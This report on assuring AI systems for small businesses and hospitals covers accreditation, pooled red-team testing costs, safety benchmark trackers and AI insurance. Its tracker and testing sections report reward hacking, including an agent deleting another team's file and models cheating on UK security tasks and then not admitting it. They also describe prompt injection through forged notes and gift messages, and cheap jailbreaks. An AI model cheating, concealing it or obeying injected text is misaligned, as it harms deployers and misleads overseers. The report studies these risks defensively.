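The Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, announced a partnership with CHAI in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025). In their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the two organizations ask hospitals to monitor AI tools locally and to check tools that influence treatment more often than those that help with paperwork. The hospital's own staff, an outside firm or the tool's vendor can do the monitoring. The guidance also advises hospitals to ask, before buying a tool, whether the vendor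 will tune or validate it on patients like their own.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. It covers how a hospital governs and monitors AI but does not validate individual tools, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes. In that respect it resembles ISO/IEC 42001. Critical access hospitals can apply, and Joint Commission leaders say in Olsen's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026) that the scheme should also work for small rural clinics. The first health system to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network that could probably have tested its own tools.

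URAC, a rival accreditor, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American Heart Association has been developing a laboratory with Dandelion Health to test predictive models for heart disease and related conditions. The laboratory is close to CHAI's original idea but much narrower.

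### What a laboratory can settle

The sepsis results suggest how a central laboratory and a hospital could divide the work.

| Question | Central laboratory | Each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work at all? | Yes, if it tests at several varied sites | Only with enough cases |
| Does it work worse for some groups of patients? | Yes, for groups that are common in its data | Rarely, because the numbers are too small |
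| Which of two products is better? | Yes, on the same patients | Seldom, because it would have to run both |
| What score should trigger a warning? | Only a starting point | Yes |
| Do the data arrive in time? | No | Yes |
| Do staff act on the warnings? | No | Yes |
| Did an update make the model worse here? | Only on the laboratory's data | Yes, if the change is large |

In 2018, a laboratory with data from several hospitals could have shown that the first sepsis model was unreliable, and hundreds of hospitals would not have had to find out separately. A laboratory with data from only one might have measured 0.83 and approved the model. A useful central report therefore gives the result at each site, so that a small hospital can see from the spread how far its own result might differ from the average.

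The local checks are hard for a small hospital even if it has the skills, because it has too few cases. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients a year, 30 of whom develop sepsis, and the model catches 18. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 41% to 77%. Michigan, with 1,345 cases, could narrow the range to between 57% and 62%.

But the small hospital can still learn something useful for little money. If the model's specificity is 0.94, it will also produce about 58 false alarms a year. A nurse who notes whether each of the 76 warnings was right would find that about 24% were, with a plausible range of 15% to 35%. A doctor could look for missed cases by checking whether a warning came in time for each of the 30 sepsis patients. At 15 minutes per patient record, that would take less than eight hours a year. Like the comparison with a doctor's judgement at Changi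 General Hospital, this work requires medical knowledge but no machine learning experience. The hospital would still need the vendor's help to retune the model.

For the retailer, a laboratory could test the agent against forged notes, but the returns folder would need a local check.

### Help for small and rural hospitals

Nong suggests copying the regional extension centres, which helped under-resourced doctors and hospitals adopt electronic records. Nong considers them very effective. But installing a records system is largely a one-time project, while a hospital has to repeat its AI checks after every update, so similar centres for AI would need lasting funding.

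Richwine and colleagues name two newer sources of help. One is the Health AI Partnership, which supports healthcare organisations in adopting AI and has a network of practice sites. The other is the federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which they think may help rural hospitals build AI skills. They give no results for either, such as how many small hospitals tested a model with outside help, what the tests found or what the hospitals changed. CHAI has partnered with the national association of community health centres and sent staff to work with health centres in Puerto Rico, but Fierce Healthcare reports no test results from that work.

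The best evidence that outside help can reach small hospitals is still the gap in the survey between hospitals that belong to a system and independent ones. But hospitals in a system share an owner or manager, and an independent hospital would have to give up some independence to get the same help.

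## Sharing the cost through pooled testing, free tools and insurance

Hospitals in the same system share experts through their common owner. Shops that use the same refund agent could share a tester even if they have different owners. They have good reason to, because a test costs a small buyer about as much as a large one. Trying forged manager's notes on the kitchenware retailer's agent takes as much work as trying them on the agent of a chain with 500 branches.

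Let *C* be the cost of the common part of a test, whose results hold for every customer of the product. It would cover forged notes, attempts to extract addresses and similar attacks. Let *c* be the cost of the local check, which covers one customer's own documents, limits and staff. If *N* deployers share the common part, each pays

*C*/*N* + *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that the common part is a thorough red-teaming exercise costing $60,000, each local check costs $5,000 and 40 deployers take part. Each deployer then pays $6,500 instead of $65,000. At about $1.30 to the pound, the retailer's bill falls from £50,000 to £5,000, or from 33 months of its losses from wrong refunds to just over three months.

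Most of the saving comes from the first few dozen members. Ten deployers would pay $11,000 each, and 400 would still pay $5,150 each, because pooling doesn't reduce the cost of the local check. Pooling also makes retests cheaper. If the common part needs a $12,000 retest after each of 11 updates in a year, a shop on its own would pay $132,000 for the retests, while a member of a 40-shop pool would pay $3,300.

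The members have to run the same version of the agent. If half use version 3.1 and half use version 3.4, they form two pools of 20, and each shop's share of the common part doubles to $3,000.

### Who would organise the pool

When a shared test shows that a forged note fools the agent and the vendor fixes the flaw, every customer gets the fix, so some can free-ride by letting others pay for the test. Suppose a $60,000 test is worth $4,000 to each of the 40 shops, or $160,000 in total. Each shop does best if the others pay, so the pool can shrink until 15 members remain, each paying $4,000. If one more leaves, the test costs each remaining member more than it is worth to them.

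An organiser could collect pledges from shops and charge them only once enough had signed, or give the detailed report only to members. It would be simpler to bill someone who already collects money from all the shops, or who can pay without collecting from them.

| Organiser | Who pays in the end | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's supplier | All its customers, through the price | It can repair what the test finds | It chooses the tester and the scope |
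| A trade body | Members, through their fees | Its members bear the losses | Members may use many different products |
| A public programme | Taxpayers | It can reach firms that would never buy a test | Funding can stop |
| A public tracker | The tester or its sponsors | Anyone can use it at once | It tests models, not a shop's application |

The supplier can usually spread the cost of a test across far more customers than anyone else can. A vendor with 4,000 customers could recover a $60,000 test by charging each of them $15. AIUC-1 certification already works roughly this way, but it has the conflicts of interest that arise when a vendor pays for its own assessment.

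A trade body would probably be a stricter buyer. If it had 400 members using ten different agents, testing all ten would cost $600,000, or $1,500 a member, which is no more than each shop would pay in the 40-shop pool. But members that use no AI might object to paying, and competing shops might not want to show each other their failures.

Public money reaches more firms through common tests than through local checks. With $1 million, a government could pay for 16 common tests or half the cost of 400 local checks. If each tested product had 400 small customers, the common tests would reach 6,400 firms. Common tests need continuing funding, however, and the planners of America's health assurance laboratories never settled who would provide it. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox has lasted longer, but it takes applications one at a time.

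Governments could also encourage assurance through their own purchases. Wahl relays a recommendation from Partnership on AI that public buyers count independent assurance in a supplier's favour, and make it a condition of eligibility once the market matures. If a council required a test from its chatbot supplier, a shop using the same version of the chatbot would benefit by free-riding on that test.

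### What a free tracker can tell a buyer

On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and lets anyone reuse the results.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The retailer's agent might take a similar shortcut and pay unwarranted refunds if its instructions rewarded it for closing complaints quickly, since a refund closes most complaints.

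Another benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is in material the agent reads while it works, such as a gift message in which a customer might hide one. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives several of the scores.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance that at least one of 15 injection attacks works |
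|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Not in the report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | A little above the best |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not in the report | 2.3% (the best) |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Not in the report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Not in the report |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not in the report | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not in the report | 94.3% |

The large differences are informative. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition that November, where 11.4% of attempts on it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for the hardest model. If the retailer's vendor were about to switch to a model with scores like Nemotron's, the retailer should have its £50 refund cap in place first.

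Small differences between scores mean much less. The cheating benchmark has only 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the retailer shouldn't use this benchmark to choose between the two.

Readers can also misunderstand the numbers, as Faisal does in reporting the 94.3% as the share of attack attempts that succeeded. It is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, about 17% of single attempts succeed against Nemotron and about 0.16% against Gemini 4 Argon.

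A low cheating rate also does not carry over to every task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated on cyber security tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, and most did not admit it when asked.

Other free comparisons are further from the shop's concerns. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models could be made to do so for under $300 each, while the other two could not be broken in the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Few of a kitchenware shop's customers are likely to ask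 about chemical weapons, and a model that answers harmless questions well may still refuse a refund that the shop owes.

Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron came last on injection, which is some evidence of Gray Swan's impartiality.

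The tracker's main limit for a small deployer is that it tests models before anyone has built a shop's agent around them. It can't show that the returns folder contains an old policy, that refunds have no upper limit or that employees approve them without reading them. The vendor may also have added filters that make the agent safer than its model, or permissions that make it more dangerous. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that the results matter to firms that host an open-weight model themselves and want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. A shop that buys a finished agent has to ask the vendor which model it uses before it can apply the results.

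Asking that question and checking the tracker takes perhaps half an hour. In the cost formula, the tracker covers part of *C* and none of *c*. If the score is bad, the retailer has good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation. If it is good, the retailer can shift some of its testing budget from generic attacks to its own policies.

### Free tools and AI agents that run tests

With free software such as Promptfoo, nearly all the cost of a test is staff time, and AI agents may reduce some of that.

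Google and three Singapore government bodies tried using computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen as a person would, to test the safety of chatbots. They did this in a sandbox, separate from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, that opened in August 2025 and ran for about four months. In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the organisers conclude that the agents could reliably run large-scale safety tests on chatbots in various languages and formats with much less manual effort, though the method is not entirely free of errors.

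The summary gives no error rate or cost, so we can't tell from it whether an agent is good enough to replace a tester. But the approach would suit a small firm, because an agent that types into the ordinary chat window doesn't need a connection like the one that took the developer of Changi Airport's chatbot a week to build. The retailer would still need a test copy.

The agents in the sandbox worked from screenshots, and the organisers suggest adding other techniques where accuracy matters and the screen is crowded. An agent that misreads £180 as £18 would mark a serious failure as a pass, so the retailer should score payments from the refund log. The organisers also warn that hidden instructions can trick an agent into unintended actions. A testing agent reads whatever the other system writes, so it should have no access to the shop's live accounts.

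A testing agent might cheat too. If it reports 300 completed tests, the IT contractor can check that the test copy recorded 300 conversations. The contractor can also plant a few faults and see whether the agent finds them. In another of the Singapore trials, an agent that checked government websites found dead pages and filler text that the organisers had planted.

How often a small firm tests affects whether building competence this way costs less than buying it. Suppose a contractor charges £50 an hour and needs 80 hours to learn the tools and set up a first test, while an outside firm needs 50 hours at £100. The first test costs £4,000 in-house and £5,000 outside, though the outside firm's test is probably better. If the next year's test takes the contractor 20 hours and the outside firm 30, the two-year totals are £5,000 and £8,000. The manager spends about the same amount of time either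 way. But if the contractor leaves after the first year, the small firm has to pay for the 80 hours again and saves nothing.

The retailer could do better by combining the two. It could pay an outsider to design the first test and another £500 for five hours of teaching, then have the contractor rerun the cases with free software. It would pay for the outsider's knowledge of attacks once and do the cheaper reruns in-house. The reruns wouldn't satisfy a hotel chain that wanted independent evidence, but the retailer could use them to check whether October's model update had broken anything.

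### What AI insurance covers

Insurance spreads the cost of failures among many firms, and insurers could also encourage them to test. In the United States, it has become risky for a shop to assume that its existing policies cover its AI agent.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published six forms in July 2025 that exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have been able to add them to general liability policies since January 2026 (Recamara, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, 2026). By the end of July, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026). Nearly all of them concerned types of cover that contractors and small businesses commonly carry.

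Those figures come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, and they count filings rather than policies. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally points out that an insurer that files an exclusion may not have applied it yet. Kenneally runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

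The broadest form excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI, however small the AI's part was. If an American shop's AI agent told a customer that a glass dish was safe on a gas hob and the dish shattered and hurt someone, the shop might have to pay the claim itself. General liability insurance would never have covered wrong refunds, because it pays for harm to other people. British insurers write their own policies, so the retailer would have to check what its own policy excludes.

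Many policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims. Suppose the agent gives one customer another's address, but nobody has broken into the shop's systems. If the shop has a cyber policy that pays after a "security breach", the insurer might cover its costs or might argue that no breach took place.

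Specialist AI policies exist, but Kenneally describes them as usually narrow, with low limits for the risk involved. She advises buyers to check what triggers a payment, what share of each loss they must bear and what the policy excludes. Some products add AI liability to a cyber policy, and others pay when an AI system falls below a measured level of performance. Armilla, Wahl's company, sells vendors warranties on how well their products perform. A warranty that paid whenever more than 1% of refund decisions were wrong would suit the retailer, though both sides would first have to agree on a test.

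Insured firms usually still bear small losses themselves. If the retailer had to pay the first £2,500 of any claim, its insurer would pay nothing towards the 50 wrong refunds of £30 that the agent makes each month, even though they add up to £18,000 a year.

### Whether premiums reward safer practice

techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* says insurers base premiums on the kind of AI system a firm uses, what it decides, how much harm it could do and the safeguards around it. Dawson and Wahl (2026), who both work for Armilla, argue in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that insurers should also use evaluation results, so that safer firms pay less. Wahl calls lower premiums for assured firms the right long-term model but concedes that methods for measuring the risk are still maturing, and gives no figures for discounts.

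Test results would help insurers even if they made nobody safer. Suppose half of the applicants for a policy have safe agents with expected claims of £500 a year, and half have risky ones with expected claims of £2,500. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least £1,500. If the safe firms won't pay more than £1,000, they leave, and the price for the rest rises to £2,500. Insurers call this adverse selection. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found high demand for AI cover in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries but warned insurers about adverse selection. A good test would let an insurer charge each group its own price, which would lower premiums for firms that were already safe.

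The discount will change what a firm does only if it is worth more than the extra work, and for a small firm it rarely will be. If the retailer paid £3,000 a year for cover and a test earned it 15% off, it would save £450, less than a tenth of its £5,000 share of a pooled test. The same discount would save a company that paid £300,000 a year £45,000. Because premiums grow with the size of the buyer while the cost of a test stays the same, discounts mostly benefit firms that could have afforded the test anyway.

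The conditions that cyber insurers set are a more promising precedent. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which staff confirm each login with a second device. Such a condition works on small firms as well as large ones, because a firm needs the cover whatever the size of its discount. It is harder to say how many losses these conditions have prevented. The best-known British figure is that firms with Cyber Essentials certification make 92% fewer claims, but this could be largely because careful firms choose to get certified.

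Insurers also knew which controls to demand for cyber risk, but they mostly don't for AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber controls would have helped partly in 28 of them and not at all in the other 329. By contrast, the five Cyber Essentials controls would have helped at least partly in all 45 real breaches that British researchers reconstructed. Kenneally sorted the incidents alone and has a product to sell, and incidents that reach the news aren't typical. But her main finding is plausible, since requiring a second device to log in can't stop an AI agent from paying a refund it has permission to pay. Hinton's article quotes Kenneally as saying that none of these controls can establish that an AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority".

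Deployers who share a product can test it cheaply, but their losses are harder to insure. Suppose 40 shops use the same agent and each has a 5% chance a year of a £20,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay £40,000 a year and has less than a 1% chance of owing £140,000 or more. If one bad model update causes all the failures, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 5% chance of owing £800,000 at once. Kenneally thinks ordinary insurance would struggle to absorb failures that hit many customers together. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares the situation to 2008, when insurers lost heavily on mortgage-based investments whose risks they couldn't assess.

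That danger gives an insurer a reason to pay for the pool's test. If it expects $4,000 a year in claims from each of 40 shops, and a $60,000 test leads to repairs that halve those claims, it saves $80,000. If it covers only 20 of the shops, it would save $40,000, so the test isn't worth buying, and the other shops' insurers would benefit without paying. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how insurers have solved this kind of free-riding before by sharing the bill for electrical standards and car crash ratings.

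Those insurers took decades, even with long records of fires and crashes to work from. People in the assurance trade don't seem to be relying on AI insurers to do the same. Pratt reports that attendees at Partnership on AI's workshop chose promoting insurance less often than legislation or transparency as a way to raise demand for assurance.

If the retailer buys a policy, it should ask the insurer in writing whether the cover continues after the vendor changes the model. A policy priced on a test in March may not pay for a fault introduced by a model change in October.
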